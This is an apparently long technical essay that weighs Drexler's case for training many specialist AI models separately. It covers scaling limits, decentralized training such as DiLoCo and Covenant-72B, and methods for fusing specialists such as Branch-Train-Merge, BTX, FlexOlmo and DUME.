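Even with 340,000 updates, a three-month training run has 23 seconds for each one. Larger runs have less time per update, but that time can't shrink forever, because within each update every layer of the network has to wait for the layer before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated when this becomes a serious problem. In their model of a three-month run, chips start to spend much more of their time idle once the run exceeds about 10^28 arithmetic operations, partly because communication between them is slow. Above about 10^31 operations, the run can't finish in three months.

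The lower limit was about a hundred times the largest training run of 2024, and they expected the largest runs to reach it in about three years. Better connections between chips, larger batches, or wider networks with fewer layers would raise the limit. Separate training would also help, because a developer who splits 10^29 operations into a hundred runs of 10^27 stays below the limit in every run. Sequential steps are therefore a bottleneck that separate training can relieve, but so far they matter only for the largest runs.

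### The square of model size

The computation needed to train a model grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Developers usually increase the two together, so it grows with the square of the model's size. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler calculated that the computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion or, "considering only computational costs", 10,000 models with 5 billion.

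Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. As Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain, running the model on a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradients takes twice as many operations. The table assumes 20 tokens per parameter for illustration.

| Models | Parameters each | Tokens each | Operations in total | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
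| 1 | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | 10 trillion |
| 100 | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | 100 trillion |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10^25 | 1,000 trillion |

Drexler's arithmetic is right for any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. But as the last column shows, the 10,000 small models together have to process 100 times as many tokens as the large one, because the total number of tokens for a fixed budget grows with the square root of the number of models.

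Suppose that only the original 10 trillion tokens exist and the developer divides them equally among the 10,000 specialists. Each specialist gets 1 billion tokens of its own and needs another 99 billion. If those come from a common pool of general text, 99% of the whole budget goes to teaching 10,000 models the same material. With 100 specialists, the share is 90%.

A shared checkpoint avoids this waste. The developer trains one 5-billion-parameter model on the 99 billion general tokens, then makes 10,000 copies and trains each on its own billion tokens. Training the whole collection takes about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of the large model's compute. But this comparison proves little about the collection's value, because each model has a 5-billion-parameter model's grasp of language, reasoning and everything else the fields have in common. The collection could be very useful for the compute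 or nearly useless, depending on how much of that shared ability each field needs.

The square law also depends on having enough data for the larger models. If every model trains on the same 10 trillion tokens, cost grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. The budget for the large model would then cover training ten models with 50 billion parameters, or 100 with 5 billion.

A more basic problem is that the square law gives the compute needed to train a larger model, but not how much larger the model must be to cover more fields. If four times as many fields required four times the parameters and four times the tokens, a joint model would need 16 times the compute, while four separate models would need only four times as much. But under the formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted to their language experiments, a joint model for four times as many languages takes slightly less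 compute to train than four separate ones. Languages may share more than chemistry and accounting do, so separate training could save more in other fields.

Drexler also claims that the small models run 10 to 100 times more cheaply and can together hold 10 to 100 times as much information. The first claim follows from their size, as long as one small model can do the job alone. The second is based on parameter counts. The 10,000 small models have 50 trillion parameters in total, 100 times as many as the large one, but some of those parameters store the same general knowledge in every model. If 90% of each model were common to all of them, the collection would still have about ten times the large model's capacity for distinct knowledge. It would lose its advantage only if the common share reached about 99%. This estimate is crude, because networks don't keep general and specialized knowledge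 in separate places, but it suggests that capacity is a stronger argument for specialists than training cost.

Drexler argues that small models can be good enough. He cites ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that does very well in chemistry, and notes that the best systems for vision, speech recognition and robot control are much smaller than large language models. These examples are reasonable evidence for bounded tasks but weaker evidence for jobs that need broad understanding, which he leaves to the large models that coordinate the smaller ones.

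### Data and people who know the field

Separate training adds no data and can make a shortage worse. A joint learner can learn from examples in every field, while a specialist in a field with little data gets no help from the other specialists unless it started from a shared checkpoint. Losing transfer between fields therefore does more harm when data is the bottleneck.

An important exception is data that the developer of a general model can't get at any price. For example, a hospital that won't share its patient records might still train its own model on them. In that case, separate training makes more of the existing data usable.

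In 2019 Drexler expected the shortage to ease for a different reason. People can learn from a single example, and he thought algorithms with similarly broad abilities could, almost by definition, do the same. That would help a single general learner just as much as separate learners.

Drexler's case is strongest for the expertise bottleneck. Most people who can choose a specialist model's training data and judge its answers work outside AI companies, and few of them know how to train neural networks. Drexler expects fine-tuning services and AI assistants to close this gap. Cardiologists, for example, would build a cardiology model with an AI guiding their choice of data and tests, and could update it without waiting for anyone to retrain a general model. He thinks the time between updates could fall from months to days.

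Separate training helps here because fewer people have to agree. With a joint model, a change the cardiologists want may affect the chemists, so somebody has to test it for both groups and settle any conflict. Cardiologists with their own model can make the change without consulting the chemists. This is close to what "loosely coupled" meant in the original bullet, except that the processes are groups of people.

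Still, a developer can also bring expertise into a joint model by paying cardiologists to select examples and grade answers. And if each of the 10,000 small models took one expert a year to design and test, the collection would need 10,000 years of expert work, which the comparison of computation leaves out. Drexler acknowledges that the need for this work is one reason specialization has had limited results so far. His forecast that the need will soon fall is plausible, given how well AI systems now write code, but he has no measurements to support it.

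### Skills that are hard to learn whole

A learner can fail at some tasks even with plenty of time, computation and data. The standard example is *parity*. The learner gets a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. It has to learn from examples which positions count. Suppose the string is 10110010 and the positions that count are the first, third, fourth and sixth. Those bits are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is odd.

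Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct solution does no better than random guessing. Suppose a string has 32 bits, 16 of which determine the answer, and a network has found 15 of them. The missing bit reverses the correct answer half the time, so the network is right only half the time. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and here there are almost none until the network has found all 16 bits. There are about 601 million possible sets of 16 positions, and if half the bits always count, the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the string.

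Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, showed that the task becomes easy if the training examples include intermediate results. The teacher groups the secret bits into pairs and gives the parity of each pair, then of each group of four, then of each group of eight, and so on until one answer remains. For 16 secret bits, this makes 15 results. Each depends on just two earlier values, so the network has at most about a thousand pairs to choose from, and its score improves as soon as it finds the right one.

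Wies and colleagues proved that with these labels, a simple recurrent network needs a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Without them, ordinary gradient descent needs exponentially many updates to do noticeably better than chance. This second result applies to gradient descent on the full set of examples. Other researchers have shown that training on one small batch at a time can learn parity efficiently from a specially constructed starting point. During training the network is given the correct intermediate results, but in use it has to work from its own. Wies and colleagues also proved that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates at each step. If each of the 15 steps goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

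They also tried the task on a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, the same size as BERT-base, a language model from 2018. It learned the 32-bit task easily when given intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing about the task after more than 2 million updates. Other research they cite found a similar effect in arithmetic, where a language model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers rose from about 35% to over 99% when its training examples included the intermediate steps.

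These results are a good reply to the view that end-to-end training always wins, which was roughly Shah's objection to Drexler. They support teaching a task in labeled steps, but they don't show a benefit from using separate networks, because one network learns all the steps together in both the proof and the experiment. Training a separate network for each step would probably work too, but it would also depend on the labels, which would give each network a clear and easy target.

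Intermediate labels have to come from someone who knows how to divide the task, so this bottleneck partly becomes a shortage of expertise. Wies and colleagues extend their theorem to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, by having the teacher label the output of every logic gate in a circuit for that function. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently without such labels. But a teacher who can label every gate already has a program that gives the answer, and doesn't need a neural network. Intermediate labels are therefore useful when only a few are needed, and the paper leaves open how few are enough and which practical tasks need them.

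### Modules and the number of examples

Dividing a problem into parts can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. A researcher might sample a smooth function of one variable at ten points. Sampling a function of nine variables as thoroughly takes 10^9 points, one for each combination of values. But if that function is the sum of nine functions of one variable each, about 90 points are enough.

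*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) turned this intuition into a theory of neural networks. In its model, the number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the task, but a modular network needs a number that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, provided each module receives only a low-dimensional summary of the input.

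The result relies on strong assumptions. The theory treats a network as a linear function of its parameters, which real networks aren't. The task must be a sum of parts, each part must depend on a small linear projection of the input, and the network must have the same structure. The error is also independent of the number of dimensions only when there are more training examples than parameters. With fewer examples, the error grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is still far better than exponential growth.

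Having the right structure wasn't enough in practice. In one test, Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to learn a sum of sine waves, each running in a different direction through the input space. A modular network with random starting parameters did worse than an ordinary network because it had trouble finding the directions. The researchers therefore added a step to find them before the main training. For any guess at a module's direction, they calculated how large the module's weights would have to be to fit the data. A wrong direction needs large weights, so they adjusted the guess to make the weights smaller. Networks that started from these directions needed fewer examples than either of the others, although the number still rose with the dimension of the input.

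The plain modular network did much better on a variant in which each module responded to the distance from a point. Its error was 0.56, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary network and 0.39 for the modular network with the extra step. So modules can help even without the extra step, but whether they do depends on how hard it is to find the right division.

Only the extra step in this method resembles separate training, because it searches for each module's direction in its own run. After that, all the modules must train together on the error of their combined output, because the data include only the total, not what each module should have contributed. The same was true of parity. Parts can learn separately only if each has its own target. Such targets are easy to arrange for chemistry and accounting, which already have separate exams, but hard to arrange for the steps inside a single skill.

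### A derivation in favor of agent systems

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue on theoretical grounds that a system of specialized agents learns exponentially more efficiently than a single "monolithic" model. If they were right, a single general learner would face a bottleneck that no realistic amount of data or computation could remove.

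They begin with the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that no learning algorithm beats any other when results are averaged over every conceivable problem. They take this to mean that no universal intelligence can do everything perfectly. But a team of specialists with a router is, taken as a whole, also a learning algorithm, so the theorem applies equally to it. The average also gives equal weight to problems with no pattern, and Liao and colleagues point out that real tasks don't resemble these. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer either specialists or a single general learner, and the argument has to rest on what they say about real tasks.

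Their first result about real tasks is what they call the Average Trap. If each task has its own best parameters θₖ, a single model with parameters θ has to compromise, and its average loss exceeds that of the specialists by about

Σ (αₖ/2) ‖θ − θₖ‖²,

where αₖ is the weight of task *k*, and the distance counts for more in directions where that task's loss rises steeply. Suppose there is one parameter, and the losses on two equally important tasks are (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². Specialists reach a loss of zero at 1 and −1. A single model does best at 0, where its loss is 1 on both tasks.

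The trap disappears if the model has room for both tasks. For example, a model with two parameters could have losses of (θ₁ − 1)² on one task and (θ₂ + 1)² on the other. Specialists that start at (0, 0) end at different parameters, (1, 0) and (0, −1), but a single model at (1, −1) has zero loss on both tasks. Liao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each loss rises in every direction around its minimum. That assumption doesn't suit large networks, in which many changes to the parameters barely affect a given task. It is also hard to reconcile with the next part of their argument, which assumes a model with practically unlimited parameters.

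They reply that the conclusion still holds for more realistic losses as long as the tasks' gradients conflict. That is true, but both gradients are zero at (1, −1), so they don't conflict there. The comparison also gives each specialist as many parameters as the single model, so ten specialists have ten times as many in total. The trap is then only the ordinary interference that occurs when a model is short of capacity.

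The claim of exponential efficiency comes from their second result, about the number of examples needed. They assume that the data for each task lie on a surface with few dimensions, *d*, inside a space with many, *D*. With *N* examples and *K* specialists, they estimate the single model's error at about *N*^(−1/*D*) and the specialists' at about *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*). If *D* is 10, *d* is 2 and *K* is 5, the single model needs 10 billion examples to reach an error of 0.1, and the specialists need 2,500.

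The enormous gap comes from treating the two sides differently. The specialists benefit from the data lying on simple surfaces, while the single model has to learn the entire ten-dimensional space, including regions where no data ever appear. But a single learner can benefit from simple surfaces too. For example, a program could store all the examples and answer each new question by copying the answer to the most similar one. If the surfaces are well separated, the most similar example will almost always come from the right task, and how close it is will depend on *d*, not *D*. This single learner improves as fast as the specialists and doesn't need a router. Boopathy and colleagues cite earlier research in which the number of examples needed likewise depends on the dimension of the surface that the data occupy. Their own result avoids this unequal treatment because the inputs in their tasks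 vary in every dimension.

Liao and colleagues first assume that the router makes no mistakes, then add a routing-error term that grows with the number of specialists. They conclude that an intermediate number of specialists is best because it balances specialization against routing error. But the term that should fall as specialists are added, *KC*/*N*^(1/*d*), rises because *K*, the number of specialists, is in the numerator. As written, both terms are smallest when there is only one agent. Liao and colleagues could repair this by assuming that *d* shrinks as the tasks become narrower, but they don't say by how much.

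Their formula also covers tasks that overlap. The specialists' advantage shrinks as the overlap grows, and reaches zero only when the tasks are identical. But the formula leaves out transfer. When tasks overlap, a joint learner can learn the shared part from all *N* examples, while each specialist trained from scratch has only its own *N*/*K*. With that benefit included, either approach can have the advantage, as the experiments on languages and reasoning skills found.

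The paper later extends the argument from a simple router to networks of agents that pass work to one another. It multiplies each agent's error by how strongly the final result depends on that agent, which is a sensible way to decide where to put a checker. But it uses the same error rates as before, so its argument for an exponential advantage has the same flaw.

Even if the derivation were sound, it would have little bearing on training specialists separately. Liao and colleagues accept that a mixture-of-experts model fits their analysis of routing, and developers usually train such a model as a single network. The paper cites LoRA, which adapts a general model to a new task by training a small number of added parameters, as evidence that specialists need less data. But a specialist made that way needs little data because the general model it starts from has already learned most of what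 it needs.

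## Training one model on loosely connected machines

Drexler's "loosely coupled" training processes could exchange information rarely or never. If several data centers train copies of one model and merge the copies every few hours, they communicate rarely, but whatever each one learns ends up in the same parameters. A chemistry model and an accounting model that train without any contact never share what they learn. Drexler's argument needs learners of this separate kind, because he wanted to compose narrow systems. The best-tested methods for infrequent communication are for data centers that build a single model together, so their success doesn't support his inference.

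### From every update to every 500

In *data-parallel training*, the standard way to train one model on many machines, each machine holds a full copy of the model and takes a different share of each batch. Each machine computes a gradient from its share, then the machines average their gradients over the network and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. Every machine has to exchange a gradient as large as the model at every update, and all of them wait for the slowest. That works inside one building with very fast cables. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years this way over home internet connections.

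DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets the copies drift apart for a while before merging them. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out the procedure:

1. Every site starts the round with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site *i* trains its copy on its own data for *H* ordinary updates, without contacting the others, and ends with parameters θᵢ.
3. Each site calculates the difference θ − θᵢ, and the sites average these differences over the network.
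4. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, treats the average difference as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the new θ, and the next round begins.

For example, suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.80 and 0.90. The average change is a drop of 0.15, so averaging the copies would give 0.85. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also adds momentum, a share of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it can end up well below 0.85. Douillard and colleagues found that averaging without momentum worked poorly.

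The interval *H* determines how loosely the sites are connected. With *H* = 1 and plain gradient descent at both levels, DiLoCo is the same as data-parallel training. Douillard and colleagues mostly used *H* = 500.

### The bandwidth calculation

A model with 10 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it once over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing time for one update of such a model at 0.8 seconds, so data-parallel training over this link would leave the chips idle more than 99% of the time. If the sites exchange parameters only once every 500 updates, sending them takes an average of about 0.3 seconds per update, and the chips are busy about 70% of the time.

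This estimate leaves out several sources of delay. Each site has to receive data as well as send it, total traffic grows with the number of sites, real links run below their rated speed, and the other sites still have to wait for the slowest one. The estimate also leaves out the time that can be saved by compressing the data and by sending it while training continues.

The training of INTELLECT-1, a model of this size with 10 billion parameters, gives a rough check on the estimate. It used up to 14 sites, which sent 8-bit numbers to halve the data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each exchange still took 8.3 minutes on average, about three times the estimate. The sites nevertheless spent 82% of the time computing, because they exchanged parameters only every 100 updates and each update took about 23 seconds on their small clusters.

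### Quality as models and sites multiply

In the original DiLoCo experiment, communicating rarely did not make the model worse. Douillard and colleagues took a partly trained model with 150 million parameters and continued training it at eight sites. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same computation and 500 times as much communication.

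Charles and colleagues tested whether this holds for larger models. They tuned DiLoCo and data-parallel training separately on models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. In DiLoCo, the sites merged their models every 30 updates. Both methods trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than data-parallel training's.

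| Parameters | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These are small differences. By the study's fitted trend, a loss 1.1% higher is about what a data-parallel model a tenth smaller would reach.

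Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data-parallel training as models grow. This trend is clear up to 2.4 billion parameters, but beyond that the gap with four sites stays at about 0.3%. The results for the two largest models also depend on settings that the researchers predicted rather than tuned. When they predicted the settings in a different way, the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model trained with DiLoCo at one site rose from 2.086 to 2.103. That change is larger than the difference between data-parallel training and either multi-site result at that size. The safest reading is that the two methods perform about equally well with up to four sites.

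DiLoCo at a single site saves no communication, yet with the better settings it beat data-parallel training at every model size. The outer optimizer evidently helps by itself, so comparing multi-site DiLoCo with data-parallel training hides some of the performance lost by splitting up the work. Compared with DiLoCo at one site, eight sites did about 1.5% worse at 2.4 billion parameters, and two sites did equally well at 10 billion.

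### Training without waiting

DiLoCo's sites still have to wait for each other at the end of each round. Letting every machine send its gradient as soon as it is ready would avoid the wait, but it creates another problem. *LACCO* (2026) explains that by the time a slow machine's gradient arrives, other machines have already changed the model, so the gradient was computed for an out-of-date version.

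*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, handles this by merging parameters rather than gradients. It divides the model into 24 fragments and merges a different one at each step, so data crosses the network steadily instead of in bursts. A central program collects the fragment from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged version. Sites keep training during this process, and a site that breaks down can rejoin later.

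The main benefit is that training survives hardware failures. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled sites spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that can continue on the remaining chips. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives only 27% for a weaker baseline that can't continue on the remaining chips. Under the simulated failures, models with 5 billion parameters scored almost the same on text, averaging 69.8 with decoupled sites and 69.7 with data-parallel training.

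Results after fine-tuning were less even. Without simulated failures, the decoupled model scored lower than the data-parallel model on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but higher in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Such large differences in opposite directions don't favor either method.

The same study found that coupling the sites too loosely made the model worse. The team trained models with 2 billion parameters on eight sites whose chips ran at different speeds. When the central program waited for all eight, the average score on image tasks was 37.6. When it merged as soon as one site was ready, the score fell to 25.7, because it was usually merging the work of a single site. A short wait, no longer than one training step, brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

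Keeping the copies of the model identical seems less important. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces merging all the copies with partial exchanges that keep them close but not identical, and the model learns about as well as it does with DiLoCo.

### Models trained over the internet

Google has used the decoupled method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization. Other groups have used hardware that no single company owns. Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported the start of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter run with 18 contributors on three continents.

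Covenant-72B is much larger. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system rewarded contributors after checking that their updates reduced the model's loss. An average of 17 contributors took part in each round. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections. They could exchange updates this quickly because each contributor sent only the largest 1.6% of the changes, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds.

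Lidin and colleagues compared the result with earlier distributed models and with models trained in ordinary data centers. The last three columns show the percentage of correct answers on tests of science, common sense and general knowledge.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Trained | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Over the internet | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
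| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Over the internet | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Over the internet | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | In one data center | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | In one data center | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Consilience did no better on MMLU than random guessing, which gets 25%. *The Next Phase of Psyche*, by its developer Nous Research, presents the run mainly as proof that training at this scale over the internet was possible. Covenant-72B is a much better model. On the seven tests in the comparison, it beat K2 on three and LLaMA-2-70B on two, using a little over half as much training computation as LLaMA-2-70B.

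Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fully controlled. The models were trained on different data, and Covenant-72B's training ended with higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics. LLaMA 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement by 2026 standards. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the number used in the largest training run of 2024. Covenant-72B shows that distributed training can produce a respectable large model, but the controlled experiments on smaller models are better evidence of how much the method reduces quality.

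DiLoCo and its relatives also require every site to have enough memory for the whole model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes how his team at Macrocosmos avoided this by dividing a model with 100 billion parameters into 16 groups of layers, putting each group on a different machine, and running three copies of this chain. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place. The run covered only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, so it tested the system but didn't produce a useful model. This method also couples machines more tightly than DiLoCo does, because each machine needs results from the one before it at every step.

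### One model, one set of parameters

These methods largely remove the need for very high bandwidth between machines, and so the need to put them all in one place. That could matter a great deal if electricity becomes scarce. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a training run that uses 10 gigawatts, which would be easier to find across many sites than at one.

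By default, Douillard and colleagues sorted their training text into clusters of similar material and gave each site a different cluster, so each site specialized somewhat between mergers. The final perplexity was 15.02, about the same as the 15.08 they got by dividing the text at random. This is good evidence that sites can train on different material, but the sites merged their copies 128 times during training. Merging can still cause interference. If one site raises a parameter by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, the average change is zero and neither site keeps what it learned there, whereas two separate specialists would each keep their own change. Merging less often also did some harm, with perplexity 2.9% higher when sites merged every 1,000 updates than when they merged every 50.

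DiLoCo reduces the number of sequential updates because it works well with larger batches. By the formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted, the best batch for a 10-billion-parameter model is about three times as large with two sites as with data-parallel training, so the model needs about a third as many updates. DiLoCo at one site already doubles the best batch, so much of this gain comes from the outer optimizer. Larger batches ease the limit set by the critical batch size but don't remove it. In the original experiment, a single model that made eight times as many sequential updates reached a perplexity of 14.72, better than DiLoCo's 15.02 with the same data and computation, though it took eight times as long. Adding sites also stopped helping, as 64 sites did slightly worse than 16 despite using four times the computation.

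Infrequent communication also does not reduce the total computation that training requires. Covenant-72B's contributors had to carry out as many operations as a data center would to train the same model on the same tokens. Spreading the work out lets a developer use chips that would otherwise be unavailable, which may lower the price of each operation.

DiLoCo even weakens one argument for separate specialists, that they can learn from data the owners won't share, such as a hospital's patient records. It grew out of federated learning, a family of methods for training one model on data that stays where it is. The hospital could keep its records and send only the changes to the model's parameters, if it had enough hardware to hold the model and was satisfied that the changes didn't reveal too much about its patients.

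For Drexler's inference, DiLoCo is evidence that learning can proceed in parallel with little contact between sites, but only weak evidence for composing narrow systems. Its sites together train one ordinary generalist, so they don't develop different skills for a coordinator to combine.

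## Specialists trained apart and joined by a router

In a family of methods that began in 2022, each copy of a model trains on its own domain without contact with the others, and the developer joins the copies with a router only at the end. This approach, known as fusion, keeps at least part of every specialist's parameters permanently separate, whereas DiLoCo repeatedly merges its copies. Fusion is much closer than DiLoCo to the parallel, loosely coupled training that Drexler described.

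### Branch-Train-Merge

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Train one model, the seed, on text from many domains.
2. Copy it once for each domain.
3. Train each copy on its own domain, with no communication between the copies.
4. Keep all the finished specialists, and combine their predictions when the system is in use.

No joint training remains at the end. The system computes its prediction as

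p(next word) = Σ p(next word | domain *j*) × p(domain *j* | text so far),

where the first factor comes from specialist *j*, and the second is larger if that specialist has predicted the text well up to this point. Suppose a legal and a medical specialist start with equal weight, and the text so far was four times as probable under the legal one. Their weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the legal specialist gives "plaintiff" a 10% chance of coming next and the medical one gives it 0.5%, the combined estimate is 8.1%.

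Separate training made the hardware easier to find. The joint model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 128 synchronized chips, while the specialists never needed more than 16 at once after the seed phase. The specialists also completed 33% more updates per second because their chips spent less time exchanging data. A developer can add a specialist later without changing the others, or delete one to remove what it learned. With specialists of 125 million parameters, deleting the specialist for a domain raised the average perplexity in that domain from 17.2 to 26.6.

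Running every specialist takes a lot of compute, but few of them matter for any given text. Li and colleagues built 64 specialists and found that using the best eight gave almost the same results as using all of them. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) cites later research in which the best number of specialists grew with the amount of data and compute.

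### A router inside the network

A collection of separate models is awkward to develop further because developers cannot fine-tune it as one model. *Branch-Train-MiX* (BTX; Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) solved this by moving the router inside the network. Language models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feedforward layers, which process each word separately. BTX turns the specialists' feedforward layers into the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It averages the specialists' other weights, including those in the attention layers, on the assumption that these are less specialized.

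Sukhbaatar and colleagues made three copies of Llama-2 7B, a general model from Meta, and trained them separately, one on mathematics (201 billion tokens), one on code (210 billion) and one on Wikipedia (42 billion). The original model served as a fourth expert. A new router chose two of the four experts for each token at every layer. The router started out random, and the averaged layers had never been trained with the rest of the network, so BTX ended with joint training on another 80 billion tokens from all the domains.

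That last stage matters a great deal for the system but hardly changes the specialists. In shorter runs of 10 billion tokens, freezing the specialists' feedforward layers made no difference to the average score, so joint training was mainly teaching the router and repairing the averaged layers. The specialists still needed each other, because training on one subject had made them worse at others. Llama-2's score on a trivia test dropped from 58.5% to 37.1% after training on mathematics, and to 29.9% after training on code.

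The router didn't always assign problems by domain. It often sent grade-school arithmetic to the code specialist and the original Llama model, perhaps because those problems need common sense more than advanced mathematics. Without a penalty for using the specialists unevenly, the router almost stopped using the code specialist. The score on one coding test fell from 27.4% to 19.5%, while the score in grade-school arithmetic rose from 29.8% to 34.6%. Good specialists are therefore not enough, because a router can neglect one of them and never learn when it would help.

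### Fusion without pooling the data

BTX's joint stage needs everyone's data in one place, which excludes a hospital that can't share its records. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. It starts from a model trained on public text. Each data owner builds a network with two experts, both copied from the public model's feedforward layers, and trains only one of them. The other expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the new experts stay compatible with it and, through it, with each other. When experts were trained without this constraint, they diverged too much to combine well.

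The router can also come in parts. It gives each expert a score by multiplying the token's vector, *x*, by a row of numbers, *r*, that belongs to that expert. Each owner learns one row, and the developer stacks the rows to make the complete router. The difficulty is that each expert has only ever competed with the public model, so several may claim the same token. Shi and colleagues therefore give each expert a handicap, a negative number *b*, and prefer expert *i* to the public model only if

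*r*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ > *r*ₚ·*x*,

where *r*ₚ is the public model's row. Suppose the public model scores 2.0, a code expert 2.3 and a mathematics expert 2.9, and both handicaps are −0.5. The code expert drops to 1.8 and loses its claim, while the mathematics expert keeps its claim with 2.4.

Joint training is unnecessary, although the developer can improve the router afterward with public text that resembles the private data. Shi and colleagues simulated private data with seven collections, such as news, academic papers and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, the fused model did 41% better on average than the public model and 10.1% better than models merged by earlier methods. The 41% gain comes partly from data that the public model was not trained on.

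Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, replaced router training with a single calculation. Their method, DUME, takes finished specialists with the same architecture and averages everything except the feedforward layers, as BTX does. It then runs some examples from each domain through the network. At every layer this produces a matrix *X* of token vectors and a matrix *Y* that records which domain each token came from. The router's weights are

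*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*,

the standard ridge regression formula for predicting *Y* from *X*. Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the constant λ keeps the weights from growing too large. Since *X*ᵀ*X* and *X*ᵀ*Y* are sums over examples, a developer can add a domain by adding its terms, or remove one by subtracting them. The method needs very little data. With 20 labeled examples it kept over 99% of the performance it had with 820.

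Fanì and Ersoy scored the fused models as a percentage of each specialist's score in its own field. With 3-billion-parameter specialists in mathematics, languages, coding and following instructions, DUME averaged 96.8% and BTX 76.9%. With 9-billion-parameter specialists, DUME averaged 104%, but the mathematics specialist inflated that average. It had overfitted its training data and was so weak that even a system with random routing reached 109% of its score. In the other three fields, DUME averaged 95%. DUME is an effective way to join existing specialists and takes little compute, but the main experiments don't compare it with a jointly trained model.

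### Specialists for post-training

Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a useful assistant. It changes how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that FlexOlmo's frozen layers hindered post-training. A specialist in software tools, for example, has to learn special tokens that mark tool calls. With the shared layers frozen, it scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above its score of 19.6 before training. When the layers that read and write tokens could also change, it scored 46.4.

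Their method, BAR, therefore unfreezes the shared layers in stages. During mid-training, a further round of pretraining on text from one domain, the shared layers stay frozen. Fine-tuning can change the layers that read and write tokens, and reinforcement learning can change every shared layer. Only the original model's feedforward layers stay frozen throughout. The developer then averages the shared layers across the specialists and trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

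Morrison and colleagues added specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter assistant, raising its overall score from 31.3 to 49.1. Replacing the code specialist with a better one raised the combined model's coding score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category by more than two points.

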